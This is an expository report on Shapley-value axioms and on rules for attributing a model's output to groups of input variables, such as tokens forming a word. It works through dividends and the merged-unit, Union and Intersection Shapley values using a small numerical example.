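# Axioms for attributing a model's output to groups of input variables: symmetry, additivity, dummy and efficiency

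## Masking, the Shapley axioms and interaction effects

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and gives each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a column of a table, a number for its share of the model's output. It is often unclear what counts as one part. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and the word "raining" may be split into two tokens, "rain" and "-ing". *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) uses the phrase "raining cats and dogs" to show that some people divide the output among the five tokens (rain, -ing, cats, and, dogs) and others among the four words. No accepted theory settles which division is right. The choice matters because the number for "raining" need not equal the sum of the numbers for "rain" and "-ing".

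The Shapley value is a standard way to score each variable in a fixed list. Lloyd Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) showed that a few simple conditions, or axioms, leave exactly one rule for dividing a total among the members of a group who produced it together. The same axioms no longer determine a single rule for scoring sets of variables.

### From a model to a cooperative game

Shapley's result concerns cooperative games. A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a function v that gives each coalition, or set of players, S a number v(S) called its worth. To turn a model and one input into a game, researchers treat the input variables as the players and run the model on masked copies of the input. In the copy for S, the variables in S keep their real values and the others get replacement values. v(S) is the model's output on that copy, so v(N) is the output on the original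 input and v(∅) is the output when every variable is masked.

The replacement is often a fixed baseline. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, mention zero and the mean over other inputs as common choices. The survey tables in Gevaert and Saeys (2024), *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, list other methods that average the output over many possible replacements or retrain the model without the missing variables. Each choice gives a different v, so it can change which variables count as idle or interchangeable.

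The output also has to be a single number. For a classifier, both Zheng and colleagues and Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, use the log-odds of the correct label y*:

v(S) = log ( p(y* | masked input) / (1 − p(y* | masked input)) )

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 2 to a probability of about 0.88. Log-odds have no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so a variable added late, when the predicted probability is already high, can raise it only a little.

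Game theorists normally require v(∅) = 0. A model rarely outputs exactly zero when everything is masked, so Chen and colleagues and Ren and colleagues first subtract v(∅) from every worth. The subtraction does not change the difference between any two worths. It only changes the total to divide, which becomes v(N) − v(∅).

One small game will serve for all the calculations. A model has three input variables, a, b and c, and its outputs on the eight masked copies (invented here to keep the arithmetic easy) are these:

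| Visible variables | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |

Variable a raises the output by 2 on its own, and by 14, from 4 to 18, when b and c are already visible. Both numbers correctly describe a's effect, but an attribution method has to replace them with one number.

### Four axioms for single variables

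Write φ(i) for the value of variable i. The first axiom, efficiency, requires the values to add up to the whole change in output:

Σ_{i ∈ N} φ(i) = v(N) − v(∅)

Efficiency requires the three values in the example to sum to 18. Without it, the values could still rank the variables, but readers could not interpret them as shares of the output.

Symmetry concerns two variables that do the same work. If adding i to any coalition that contains neither i nor j has the same result as adding j, the two must get the same value:

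if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S ⊆ N∖{i, j}, then φ(i) = φ(j)

Additivity links different games on the same players. If v and w are two games, their sum has the worth v(S) + w(S) for each coalition S, and the axiom requires the values to add in the same way:

φ_{v+w}(i) = φ_v(i) + φ_w(i)

Additivity requires that when an ensemble's output is the sum of two models' outputs, its attribution is the sum of the attributions for the two models. Many authors use the slightly stronger condition of linearity, which also covers multiplication by constants. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, explains it with a cricket match. One cooperative game describes what each set of players is worth if their team wins the toss, and another describes what the set is worth if the team loses the toss. A player's expected share before the toss should equal the average of the player's shares in the two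 games, weighted by the chance of each result.

The fourth axiom deals with variables that do not interact with any others. Variable i is a dummy if it adds the same amount to every coalition, namely what it adds on its own, and the axiom gives it that amount:

if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = v({i}) − v(∅) for every S ⊆ N∖{i}, then φ(i) = v({i}) − v(∅)

If that constant amount is zero, masking i never changes the output, and i is a null variable. The weaker null axiom covers only this case and gives i the value 0. Gevaert and Saeys point out that the literature often uses "dummy" for both conditions. Narahari, for instance, uses it for a player whose entry never changes the worth of any coalition, which this report calls a null player.

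A three-player game from Gevaert and Saeys shows the difference between a dummy player and a null player. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 4. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 3, 5 and 7, and all three players together are worth 8. Player 1 adds 1 to every coalition it joins, so it is a dummy but not null. If each player were scored by the average worth of the coalitions that contain it, player 1 would get 4.25. If every coalition containing player 2 then became worth 3 more, player 1's score would rise to 5.75, although player 1 would still add only 1 to any coalition. The averages also fail efficiency, since before that change they add up to 15.25 and the three players together are worth only 8.

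For single variables, the null and dummy axioms are equivalent if efficiency and additivity also hold. Suppose a dummy i always adds an amount w. We can split the game into one that is worth w whenever i is present and 0 otherwise, and a remainder in which i adds nothing. In the first game, all the other variables are null and get 0, so i gets w by efficiency. In the remainder, i is null and gets 0. By additivity, i gets w in the original game, as the dummy axiom requires.

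The word "symmetry", like "dummy", needs care, because some authors use it for the condition that relabelling the players just relabels the values. Gevaert and Saeys call this condition anonymity, and it implies symmetry as defined above. Narahari's symmetry axiom is of this stronger kind, while Zheng and colleagues list both conditions and so count five axioms. Shapley's own list has three, but all these lists pick out the same rule. Shapley's third axiom, in Narahari's account, is the carrier axiom. A carrier is a set D of players such that the worth of any coalition depends only on which members of D are in it, and the axiom requires the values of a carrier's members to sum to v(D). The set of all players is always a carrier, which gives efficiency. Adding a null player to a carrier leaves it a carrier with the same worth, so that player's value must be 0.

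### The Shapley value

The rule is a weighted average of what a variable adds to each coalition of the others:

φ(i) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The weights look arbitrary until one thinks of the variables as arriving one at a time in random order. If all n! orders are equally likely, the weight is the probability that the members of S, and nobody else, have arrived before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which i raises the output on arrival. The textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* computes it this way for three adventurers who share a dragon's treasure, with one row for each order. The same layout works for the example:

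| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| b, a, c | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| b, c, a | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| c, a, b | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| c, b, a | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Every row sums to 18 because the changes in output from adding the variables one at a time add up to the total change. Efficiency therefore holds for each order, and averaging preserves it. Averaging over all the orders also ensures symmetry, since in any one order two interchangeable variables can get different amounts merely because one came first.

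### Dividends

The table of arrivals does not explain where the late gains come from. Why does a add 2 when it comes first and 14 when it comes last? The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, separates the output into the effects of particular sets of variables. For a non-empty set T it is an alternating sum of worths over the subsets of T:

I(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T| − |L|} v(L)

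For a single variable this is v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair it is the worth of the pair minus what the two members produce separately:

I(ab) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅) = 7 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 4

For the three variables together, the pairs enter with a minus sign and the single variables with a plus:

I(abc) = 18 − 7 − 7 − 4 + 2 + 1 + 3 − 0 = 6

Chen and colleagues define the same quantity step by step, and their version may be easier to grasp. Take the worth of T over and above v(∅), and subtract the dividends of all its smaller non-empty subsets. Whatever remains is the part of the output that appears only when every member of T is present. The full list for the example is:

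| T | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(T) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The seven dividends sum to 18, and the same check works for every masked copy. As Ren and colleagues state it, the output on any masked input equals v(∅) plus the dividends of all the non-empty sets that are fully visible:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ_{∅ ≠ T ⊆ S} I(T)

With only a and c visible, for example, the formula gives 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. It also explains the jump from 2 to 14. When a is added first, it contributes only I(a) = 2, but when it is added last, it also completes the sets ab, ac and abc, so it contributes 2 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 14.

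The dividend is also called the AND interaction, because its effect requires every variable in the group to be visible. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "raining", "cats", "and", "dogs". A model may have learned that the four words together mean heavy rain, and masking any one of them removes that effect. They also define an OR interaction, whose effect is present as long as at least one member is visible, but the dividends used here account for the whole output without it. Dividends can also be negative. In a network that classified three-dimensional shapes, Ren and colleagues found that the combination of a motorbike's front wheel, back frame and middle frame usually lowered the output.

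A variable is a dummy when every set of two or more variables that contains it has a dividend of zero. It is a null variable when its own dividend is also zero. None of the variables in the example is a dummy. Although I(bc) = 0, b and c do not act independently, because I(abc) is non-zero.

An input with n variables has 2^n − 1 dividends, which is over a million for 20 variables, but most of them seem to be small in trained networks. Ren and colleagues computed them for image, point-cloud and tabular classifiers and found that a few interactions had a significant effect while most were near zero. They also proved that this must happen under certain conditions, including that no interaction among more than some number of variables has any effect. That condition assumes part of what we want to find out, so measurements are better evidence about any particular model.

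### Why the axioms leave only one rule

The uniqueness proof uses unanimity games. The unanimity game on a non-empty set T, written u_T, is worth 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. Three players give seven such games, one for each non-empty set. If the coalitions are in the order a, b, c, ab, ac, bc, abc, the game u_a is the list (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1) and u_ab is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Narahari writes out all seven and then proves that, for any number of players, no unanimity game is a linear combination of the others. Suppose some linear combination with coefficients that are not all zero were worth 0 on every coalition. Among the sets with a non-zero coefficient, take one that contains no smaller such set. Every other term is zero on that set, so the combination is worth that set's coefficient, which is not zero, and this contradicts the assumption.

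There are 2^n − 1 unanimity games and 2^n − 1 non-empty coalitions, so every game with v(∅) = 0 is a combination of unanimity games in exactly one way. The coefficients are the dividends. In the example,

v = 2u_a + 1u_b + 3u_c + 4u_ab + 2u_ac + 0u_bc + 6u_abc

Now take any rule that satisfies the axioms and apply it to a single piece of this sum, say 4u_ab. Variable c never changes the worth of anything, so its value is 0 by the null condition. By efficiency, a and b together get 4. Neither of them adds anything without the other, which makes them interchangeable, so symmetry gives each of them 2. The same argument gives I(T)/|T| to each member of T in the game I(T)·u_T and nothing to the variables outside T. Additivity then requires the value in the whole game to be the sum of the values in the pieces:

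φ(i) = Σ_{T ∋ i} I(T) / |T|

Each step had only one possible result, so at most one rule satisfies the axioms. The Shapley value satisfies them, so it is that rule. Gevaert and Saeys give the proof with anonymity and dummy in place of symmetry and null, but the proof needs only the weaker conditions, symmetry and null. It doesn't need linearity either, because efficiency, symmetry and the null condition determine the split of 4u_ab directly, without first splitting u_ab and multiplying by 4.

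Each of the axioms is doing some work, as one can see by dropping them in turn. The rules below are simple alternatives, each of which breaks one of the axioms and keeps the other three:

| Rule | a | b | c | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each variable adds on its own | 2 | 1 | 3 | efficiency |
| What each variable adds in the fixed order a, b, c | 2 | 5 | 11 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all variables | 6 | 6 | 6 | null |
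| Equal shares for all variables that are not null | 6 | 6 | 6 | additivity |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 6 | none |

The last alternative agrees with the Shapley value on every piece I(T)·u_T, because the non-null variables in that piece are exactly the members of T. If it were additive, it would give 7, 5 and 6 for the whole game, but it gives each variable 6. Additivity makes the final values reflect the size of each separate interaction.

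It is also the axiom with the least obvious connection to fairness, and one may object that a person who wants to explain one model has no reason to care about sums of games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms determine the value of a game v even if they are imposed only on the subgames of v and on their sums and differences. For a model, keeping some variables masked throughout gives a subgame. The pieces in the proof are built from such subgames. For example, 4u_ab is the subgame in which only a and b can ever be visible, minus the subgame for a alone, minus the subgame for b alone. So the argument needs only one model and one input. Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, answers the objection differently, by replacing both linearity and the dummy condition with a monotonicity condition. Roughly, if a player adds at least as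 much to every coalition in one game as in another, its value must be at least as high in the first game. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this condition again leaves only the Shapley value.

### The Shapley value as an equal split

The formula φ(i) = Σ I(T)/|T| came out of the proof but is also useful by itself. Chen and colleagues credit it to Harsanyi's 1963 work. Each dividend I(T) is divided equally among the variables that jointly produce it, and a variable's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. For example, "cats" gets a quarter of whatever the heavy-rain pattern contributes to the output, plus its share of any other pattern it belongs to.

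Chen and colleagues built the formula into the design of a network, the HarsanyiNet, which gives exact Shapley values in a single run. Computing them from the definition requires running the model on all 2^n masked inputs, and sampling fewer inputs gives only approximate values. In the HarsanyiNet, a neuron is active only if every input variable it depends on is present, so each neuron represents one AND interaction. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Each neuron's term in this sum is divided equally among the variables the neuron depends on, and a variable's Shapley value is the total of its shares. The method works only for networks built this way.

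For the example, the shares are:

| Dividend | Size | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(a) | 2 | 2 | | |
| I(b) | 1 | | 1 | |
| I(c) | 3 | | | 3 |
| I(ab) | 4 | 2 | 2 | |
| I(ac) | 2 | 1 | | 1 |
| I(bc) | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| I(abc) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The totals match the averages over the six orders of arrival. Of the 7 units that a receives, 2 come from its effect alone and 5 from its shares of interactions, including 2 from its pairwise interaction with b.

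## Ways to give a group of variables one value

The eight outputs in the running example support several values for the group {a, b}. The obvious one is 12, the sum of the 7 that a gets and the 5 that b gets. Another is 7, the gain from 0 when a and b are revealed while c stays masked. A third is 15, the loss from 18 to 3 when a and b are masked in the complete input. The gain and the loss differ by 8 because the dividends I(ac) = 2 and I(abc) = 6 require c as well as members of the group. Choosing a value for {a, b} means deciding how much of those 8 units the group gets, and whether I(ab) = 4, which a and b produce without c, counts in full.

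Both choices become explicit if the value of a group S is a weighted sum of dividends:

value of S = Σ_T w(T) · I(T)

*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2026) shows which conditions lead to this form. Linearity makes a group's value a weighted sum of dividends, but the weights may differ for every S and T. If renaming the variables only renames the values, the weights can depend only on the sizes of S, T and their overlap. A third condition requires that a null variable gets 0 and that adding it to a group does not change the group's value. This condition gives weight 0 to every T that has no member in S, and it stops the weights from depending on the size of S. One weight is then left to choose for each pair of sizes |T∩S| and |T|. At least three such choices of weights agree with the Shapley value when S is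 a single variable.

### Adding up the members' values

The Shapley value splits I(T) equally among the members of T, so the sum of the Shapley values of the variables in S includes a fraction |T∩S|/|T| of I(T). The group {a, b} gets all of I(a), I(b) and I(ab), half of I(ac) and two thirds of I(abc), for a total of 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 12.

The sum of members needs no new calculation and is always consistent with the single-variable values. The groups' sums add up to 18 however the input is split. But the sum doesn't reflect how the members work together. Kępczyński and Skibski describe a game in which A and B together make one unit of a good, C and D together make another, and no other pair cooperates. Every player's Shapley value is 1/2, so the pairs {A, B} and {A, C} both get 1, even though all production stops if A and C leave and only half of it stops if A and B leave.

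### Treating the group as one variable

Hiding "rain" but showing "-ing" leaves half a word in the input. One way to avoid this is to always mask or reveal the two tokens together. In the game, this means replacing the members of S with a single player, [S], and computing that player's Shapley value.

For {a, b}, the new game uses only four of the eight outputs: 0 with everything masked, 7 with [ab] visible, 3 with c visible and 18 with both visible. [ab] adds 7 if it comes first and 15 if it comes last, so its merged-unit value is the average, 11. Variable c adds 3 if it comes first and 11 if it comes last, so its value is 7. Merging a and b has therefore raised c's value from 6 to 7, although c and the model are unchanged.

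Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto (2007), in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, call this quantity the generalized Shapley value and write it directly in terms of the original game:

Φ(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} ( |T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ) · ( v(T ∪ S) − v(T) )

*The Shapley group value* (2014) calls it the "Shapley group value", and Kępczyński and Skibski call it the "Merge Shapley value".

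The weight of I(T) is 1/(|T∖S| + 1) for every T that meets S, because the merged group counts as one player and shares the dividend equally with the members of T outside the group. In the example, [ab] and c each get half of I(abc) = 6, so the group gets 3 from it instead of 4. The other dividends contribute the same as before, so the total falls from 12 to 11. The two weights differ only when T contains at least two members of the group and at least one outsider. Merging therefore doesn't change the group's value if the model has no interactions among three or more variables.

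Marichal and colleagues also derive the value from a random experiment. Suppose each variable outside the group is visible with probability x, independently of the others. Revealing the group then raises the output on average by

Σ_{T∩S ≠ ∅} x^{|T∖S|} · I(T)

For {a, b} this is 7 + 8x. It equals 7 when c is always masked and 15 when c is always visible, and its average over all x between 0 and 1 is 11.

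Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018), in *Evaluating groups with the generalized Shapley value*, use this number to choose groups. In their applications, an outside decision maker picks the members, who need not know one another. For instance, an advertiser may choose a product's first users, or the police may choose which members of a network to arrest. They argue against ranking groups by v(S), because doing so assumes that nobody outside the group is active. They also show that the best individuals need not form the best group. When they estimated values by simulation for the network behind the Bali bombing, the first-ranked and third-ranked members together came only 15th among the pairs. Their value as a pair was 0.350, slightly below the 0.358 of the first-ranked member alone. The first-ranked member already had all of the third-ranked member's direct contacts.

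### What the axioms of the merged-unit value rule out

Marichal and colleagues start with five axioms for a rule that gives every group a value. The table pairs each axiom with a simple rule that violates it.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of a rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Variables outside the game add nothing to a group's value | Extra credit for a variable that the model does not read |
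| Additivity | The values in a sum of two games are the sums of the values | The group's output as a percentage of v(N) |
| Positivity | If revealing variables never lowers the output, no group has a negative value | Twice the gain with all others masked, minus the gain with all others visible |
| Dummy coalition | A group that adds v(S) to every set of outside variables has the value v(S) | The sum of members |
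| Symmetry | Renaming the variables only renames the values | The gain when a word joins the words to its left |

In the example, revealing another variable always raises the output, but the rule in the positivity row gives {a, b} the value 2 · 7 − 15 = −1.

The dummy coalition axiom excludes more ways of valuing a group than the other axioms do. For example, summing the Shapley values of the group's members violates it. Suppose a game has variables 1, 2 and 3, and the output is 1 when 1 and 3 are visible and 2 is masked, and 0 otherwise. Revealing 1 and 2 together never changes the output, whether or not 3 is visible, so the axiom gives {1, 2} the value 0. But the Shapley values of 1 and 2 are 1/6 and −1/3, which sum to −1/6. The sum violates the axiom because it depends on the output when only one of the two variables is visible.

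The proof by Marichal and colleagues turns this observation into a formula. Additivity and positivity imply linearity, so a group's value is a weighted sum of the worths of all coalitions. In the unanimity game on a set K of variables outside the group S, S adds nothing, so its value must be 0. Applying this to every K, from the largest to the smallest, leaves only differences of the form v(K∪L) − v(K), where L is a subset of S. Games like the one above then show that the weight is 0 whenever L is a proper subset of S. The group's value is therefore a weighted sum of the gains v(T∪S) − v(T) from adding all of S to a set T of outside variables, with weights that sum to 1. Positivity makes the weights non-negative, and symmetry makes them depend only on the sizes of S, T and N.

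For {a, b} there are only two such gains, 7 and 15, so the five axioms still permit any value from 7 to 15. They also allow the weights to vary oddly with the size of the group. For example, they permit the chaining value, which gives I(T) the weight |S|/|S∪T| if T meets S. It agrees with the Shapley value for single variables and gives {a, b} the value 12⅓. If a fourth variable d that never affects the output is added to the group, the value rises by two thirds to 13. The chaining value therefore violates the condition that null members change nothing, even though it satisfies the dummy coalition axiom, which Flores and colleagues describe as equivalent to that condition.

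Marichal and colleagues offer three axioms that prevent this, and prove that any one of them implies the other two once the first five hold:

- Recursivity: the value of S and T together is the value of S with T always masked, plus the value of T with S always visible. In the example a gets 3 while b is masked, and b gets 8 while a is visible, which gives 11.
- Second dummy coalition axiom: when a group T that adds a constant amount joins S, the joint value is T's own value plus the value S has when T is absent.
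- Reduced partnership consistency: this concerns a group whose members change nothing until all of them are present. Its value must equal the value of the single player that replaces it.

Suppose a model outputs one unit when all five tokens of "raining cats and dogs" are visible, and zero otherwise. The tokens "rain" and "-ing" then form a partnership. Merging them leaves four equal players, so the third of these axioms gives "raining" a value of 1/4, while the chaining value would give it 2/5.

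Each of the three axioms forces a group of s variables among n to have the same weights as a single variable among n − s + 1. The values of single variables then determine the values of all groups. The last axiom, efficiency, applies only to single variables and requires their values to be Shapley values. The merged-unit value is therefore the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. If efficiency is replaced by the requirement that the values of two variables always add up to the value of the merged pair, the result is a rule based on the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions of the other variables equally and does not satisfy efficiency.

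### Removing the group one variable at a time

Merging still gives {A, B} and {A, C} the same value, 1, in the game of A, B, C and D. The merged pair {A, B} makes one unit by itself, while the merged pair {A, C} gets half of each of two units. Kępczyński and Skibski propose removing the members one after another instead. Their method computes the Shapley value of the first member, masks that member permanently, computes the Shapley value of the next member in the smaller game, and adds the results.

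In the example, a has the value 7. With a permanently masked, only b and c remain, and b has the value 1, so the total for a and b is 8. Starting with b gives 5 for b and then 3 for a, which also add up to 8. The order makes no difference because the Shapley value has a property that Roger Myerson called balanced contributions, which means that masking either variable changes the other's value by the same amount. Here that amount is 4, since masking b lowers a's value from 7 to 3 and masking a lowers b's value from 5 to 1.

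The result is the Union Shapley value:

US(S) = Σ_{T∩S ≠ ∅} I(T) / |T|

Once a has gone, no set that contains a can produce anything, so later members of the group collect nothing from those sets. Each dividend enters the total once, at the size of one member's share, however many members of T the group contains. Here are the weights of all three values for the group {a, b}:

| Dividend | Size | Sum of members | Merged-unit value | Union Shapley value |
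|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(a) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I(b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I(c) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I(ab) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| I(ac) | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| I(bc) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| I(abc) | 6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Value of {a, b} | | 12 | 11 | 8 |

The Union Shapley value does separate the two pairs of producers. {A, B} gets 1/2, and {A, C} gets 1.

Kępczyński and Skibski characterize the value in two ways. Both use efficiency for single variables only, which they call singleton-efficiency. The first characterization adds an axiom called Potential. It requires some function P that assigns one number to each whole game, such that the value of any group is the drop in P when the group leaves:

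US(S) = P(N) − P(N∖S), where P(N) = Σ_{T ≠ ∅} I(T) / |T|

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced this function for single players. In the example, P is 11 for the whole game and 3 when only c remains, a difference of 8. P equals the merged-unit value here only by coincidence. The proof is that if such a function exists, the drops in P from removing the members one at a time add up to the drop from removing them all at once, so the value must come from sequential removal. Singleton-efficiency then implies that the single-variable values are Shapley values.

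The second characterization replaces Potential with balanced contributions for groups. If S and T do not overlap, masking T permanently must change the value of S by as much as masking S changes the value of T. Masking c lowers the Union Shapley value of {a, b} from 8 to 5, and masking {a, b} lowers the value of c from 6 to 3. The sum and the merged-unit value fail this test. Both give {a, b} the value 7 without c, so the sum drops by 5 and the merged-unit value by 4, while the value of c still drops by 3. For overlapping groups, the axiom uses what is left of each group after the other is masked. If T is a single member i of S, the value of S must equal the value of i plus the value of the rest of S after i is masked, which is sequential removal again.

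Removing a and b from the complete input lowers P by 8, which is their Union Shapley value, but it lowers the model's output by 15. P is the average output with one variable visible, plus half the average with two visible, plus a third of the average with three. In the example, that is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

The values of groups do not add up to the output either. The whole input has a Union Shapley value of 11 instead of 18, and {a, b} and {c} together get 14. Kępczyński and Skibski concede that it is unclear how efficiency should extend to larger groups. In their three-player example, they list the Union Shapley value of the full set as 30, which is the worth of all the players together, but their formula gives 19.

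Redundant variables cause a different problem. Suppose either of two words raises the output from 0 to 1, and showing both also gives 1. Each word then has a dividend of 1, and their joint dividend is −1. The sum of members and the merged-unit value both give the pair 1. The Union Shapley value gives it 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.5, more than the model's entire output. Kępczyński and Skibski present sequential removal as a way to discount overlapping contributions, and they leave tests on real machine-learning features to future work. Sequential removal does discount these contributions when variables complement each other, but it overcounts when they can replace each other, which is common among neighbouring pixels.

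### Separating the part that two variables share

The three values above measure how much a group contributes, so in a model without interactions they all give the group the sum of its members' separate effects. Other measures capture how much the members gain by acting together, which is zero in such a model. Kępczyński and Skibski obtain measures of this kind by changing one axiom. Under the new axiom, a dummy variable that joins a group makes the group's value 0, because it cooperates with no other variable, instead of adding its own worth. This restricts the sum to sets T that contain all of S.

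With the weights of the Union Shapley value, this gives its counterpart, the Intersection Shapley value:

IS(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} I(T) / |T|

For {a, b} it is 4/2 + 6/3 = 4. The names come from a relation that holds for every pair of variables:

US(ij) + IS(ij) = φ(i) + φ(j)

In the example, the equation is 8 + 4 = 7 + 5. The credits of a and b overlap by 4 units, and the Union Shapley value counts this overlap once. Kępczyński and Skibski prove that, under their axioms, if a value extends the Shapley value and satisfies this equation together with its counterpart, the two must agree with the Union and Intersection Shapley values on groups of two. The equation does not determine the values of larger groups. For those, the Union Shapley value is calculated like the total area of overlapping shapes, by adding the single values, subtracting the overlaps of pairs, adding back the overlaps of triples,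 and so on. For the whole example this gives 18 − (4 + 3 + 2) + 2 = 11. Redundant variables have a negative overlap. The two interchangeable words have an overlap of −1/2 and a Union Shapley value of 1.5, so the sum is still 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

The merged-unit value also has a counterpart, the older interaction index of Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens, which uses only interactions that contain the whole group. The value φ(S) of Zheng and colleagues does too, although they intend it as an attribution.

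### Choosing between the values

The three rules give a group different values when the output needs every variable. In the example with five tokens, the word "raining" gets 2/5 as a sum of members, 1/4 as a merged unit and 1/5 as a Union Shapley value. Flores and colleagues prove that a group's value in this case determines the whole rule, provided that the rule is linear, null members have no effect, and a balance condition holds. The balance condition requires the presence of j to change what i adds to a group by as much as the presence of i changes what j adds to it. The rule must be the merged-unit value if a group of c out of n variables gets 1/(n − c + 1) when all n are necessary, and the sum of members if the group gets c/n. The same proof works with 1/n and gives the Union Shapley value.

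The axioms that the three values share therefore don't determine which one to use. That choice requires judging whether a group of two indispensable tokens should get twice the value of a single one, the same value, or something in between.

This judgement can reverse a ranking. Flores and colleagues study a network of nine people in which a hub links two centres, and each centre has three contacts of its own. A set of people is worth 1 if it has more than one member and is connected, and 0 otherwise. Each centre has a Shapley value of about 0.386, and the hub has 0.361. The Union Shapley values in the table follow from the figures Flores and colleagues report.

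| Pair | Sum of members | Merged-unit value | Union Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both centres | 0.772 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| One centre and the hub | 0.747 | 0.668 | 0.404 |

The two centres can communicate only through the hub, so as a unit they depend on it. A centre and the hub are already connected, which makes them the better pair to recruit. The two centres are the better pair to remove, because once one is gone, the other still has a value of 1/8, while the hub has only 1/56.

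A theorem by Flores and colleagues explains the difference between the last two columns. The merged-unit value of a pair is the sum of the Shapley value of one member, the Shapley value of the other after the first is removed, and a term for how much each raises the effect of the other. The first two terms add up to the Union Shapley value. For {a, b}, they are 7 and 1. Revealing a raises what b adds by 4 when c is masked and by 10 when c is visible. The theorem weights these increases by 1/3 and 1/6, so the third term is 3 and the total is 11.

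The right value for "raining" therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. The sum of members measures how much of the output belongs to "rain" and "-ing" when all five tokens divide it. The merged-unit value measures how much belongs to "raining" when words are the smallest parts that can be shown or hidden. The Union Shapley value helps a reader find a few variables that together disable as many separate patterns as possible, provided the variables are not substitutes for one another. The Intersection Shapley value measures how much of the credit of "rain" and "-ing" comes from patterns that need both. A reader who only wants to know what the model does with the word alone, or without it, can run the model on those two inputs and needs no weights.

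## Symmetry, additivity and dummy for groups

The Intersection Shapley value of {a, b} is 4 and the sum of members is 12. Yet both rules are additive, do not depend on the variables' names and assign each single variable its Shapley value. Adding a null variable, one that does nothing, to a group leaves the sum of members unchanged but reduces the Intersection Shapley value to 0. Each result follows from a different version of the dummy axiom for sets. Symmetry also has several versions, while additivity has only one.

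### Three versions of symmetry

Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, use anonymity, the condition that renaming the variables only renames the scores. If π is a renaming, πv is the game under the new names and π(S) is the set S under the new names, then

score of π(S) in πv = score of S in v

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead uses a condition about exchanging two variables. If i and j have the same effect on every coalition that contains neither, then T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j} must get the same score for every such coalition T. For example, if adding "cats" always changes the output by the same amount as adding "dogs", then {raining, cats} and {raining, dogs} must get the same score.

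Anonymity implies this condition, because swapping the names of i and j leaves the game unchanged and turns T ∪ {i} into T ∪ {j}. The converse is false. For example, a rule could double all its scores whenever the variable named a raises the output on its own. It would still treat interchangeable variables alike within any one game, but renaming a could change every score.

That rule is not additive, and for many additive rules the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose a rule is linear and gives 0 to every set that contains a null variable. In the game u_ac + u_bc, a and b are interchangeable, so {a, c} and {b, c} get the same score. Since b is null in u_ac and a is null in u_bc, {a, c} gets its whole score from u_ac and {b, c} gets its whole score from u_bc. The score of {a, c} in u_ac therefore equals the score of {b, c} in u_bc. Repeating such swaps shows that only the sizes of the sets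 matter.

A stronger symmetry condition applies to whole coalitions. Two coalitions A and B of equal size are equivalent if v(T ∪ A) = v(T ∪ B) for every T that contains no member of either, and equivalent coalitions must get the same value. In the running example, {a, b} and {a, c} are equivalent because together they include every variable, so T can only be empty, and the output is 7 for each. But the sum of members gives them 12 and 13, the merged-unit value gives them 11 and 12, and the Union Shapley value gives them 8 and 10.

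All three rules satisfy anonymity, so anonymity does not imply coalition exchange. The test for equivalence leaves out what happens when only part of a coalition is visible, and here b alone is worth 1 while c alone is worth 3. Using the gain v(S) − v(∅) as the value of S does satisfy coalition exchange. For most purposes, it is enough to require that A and B get the same value if some renaming turns A into B and leaves the whole game unchanged. This weaker requirement follows from anonymity.

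### Additivity carries over unchanged

For sets, additivity means that the score of S in v + w is its score in v plus its score in w. It implies that multiplying v by a rational number multiplies the score by the same number, but unlike linearity, it doesn't imply this for all real numbers. So additivity doesn't determine a set's score in √2 · u_T from its score in u_T.

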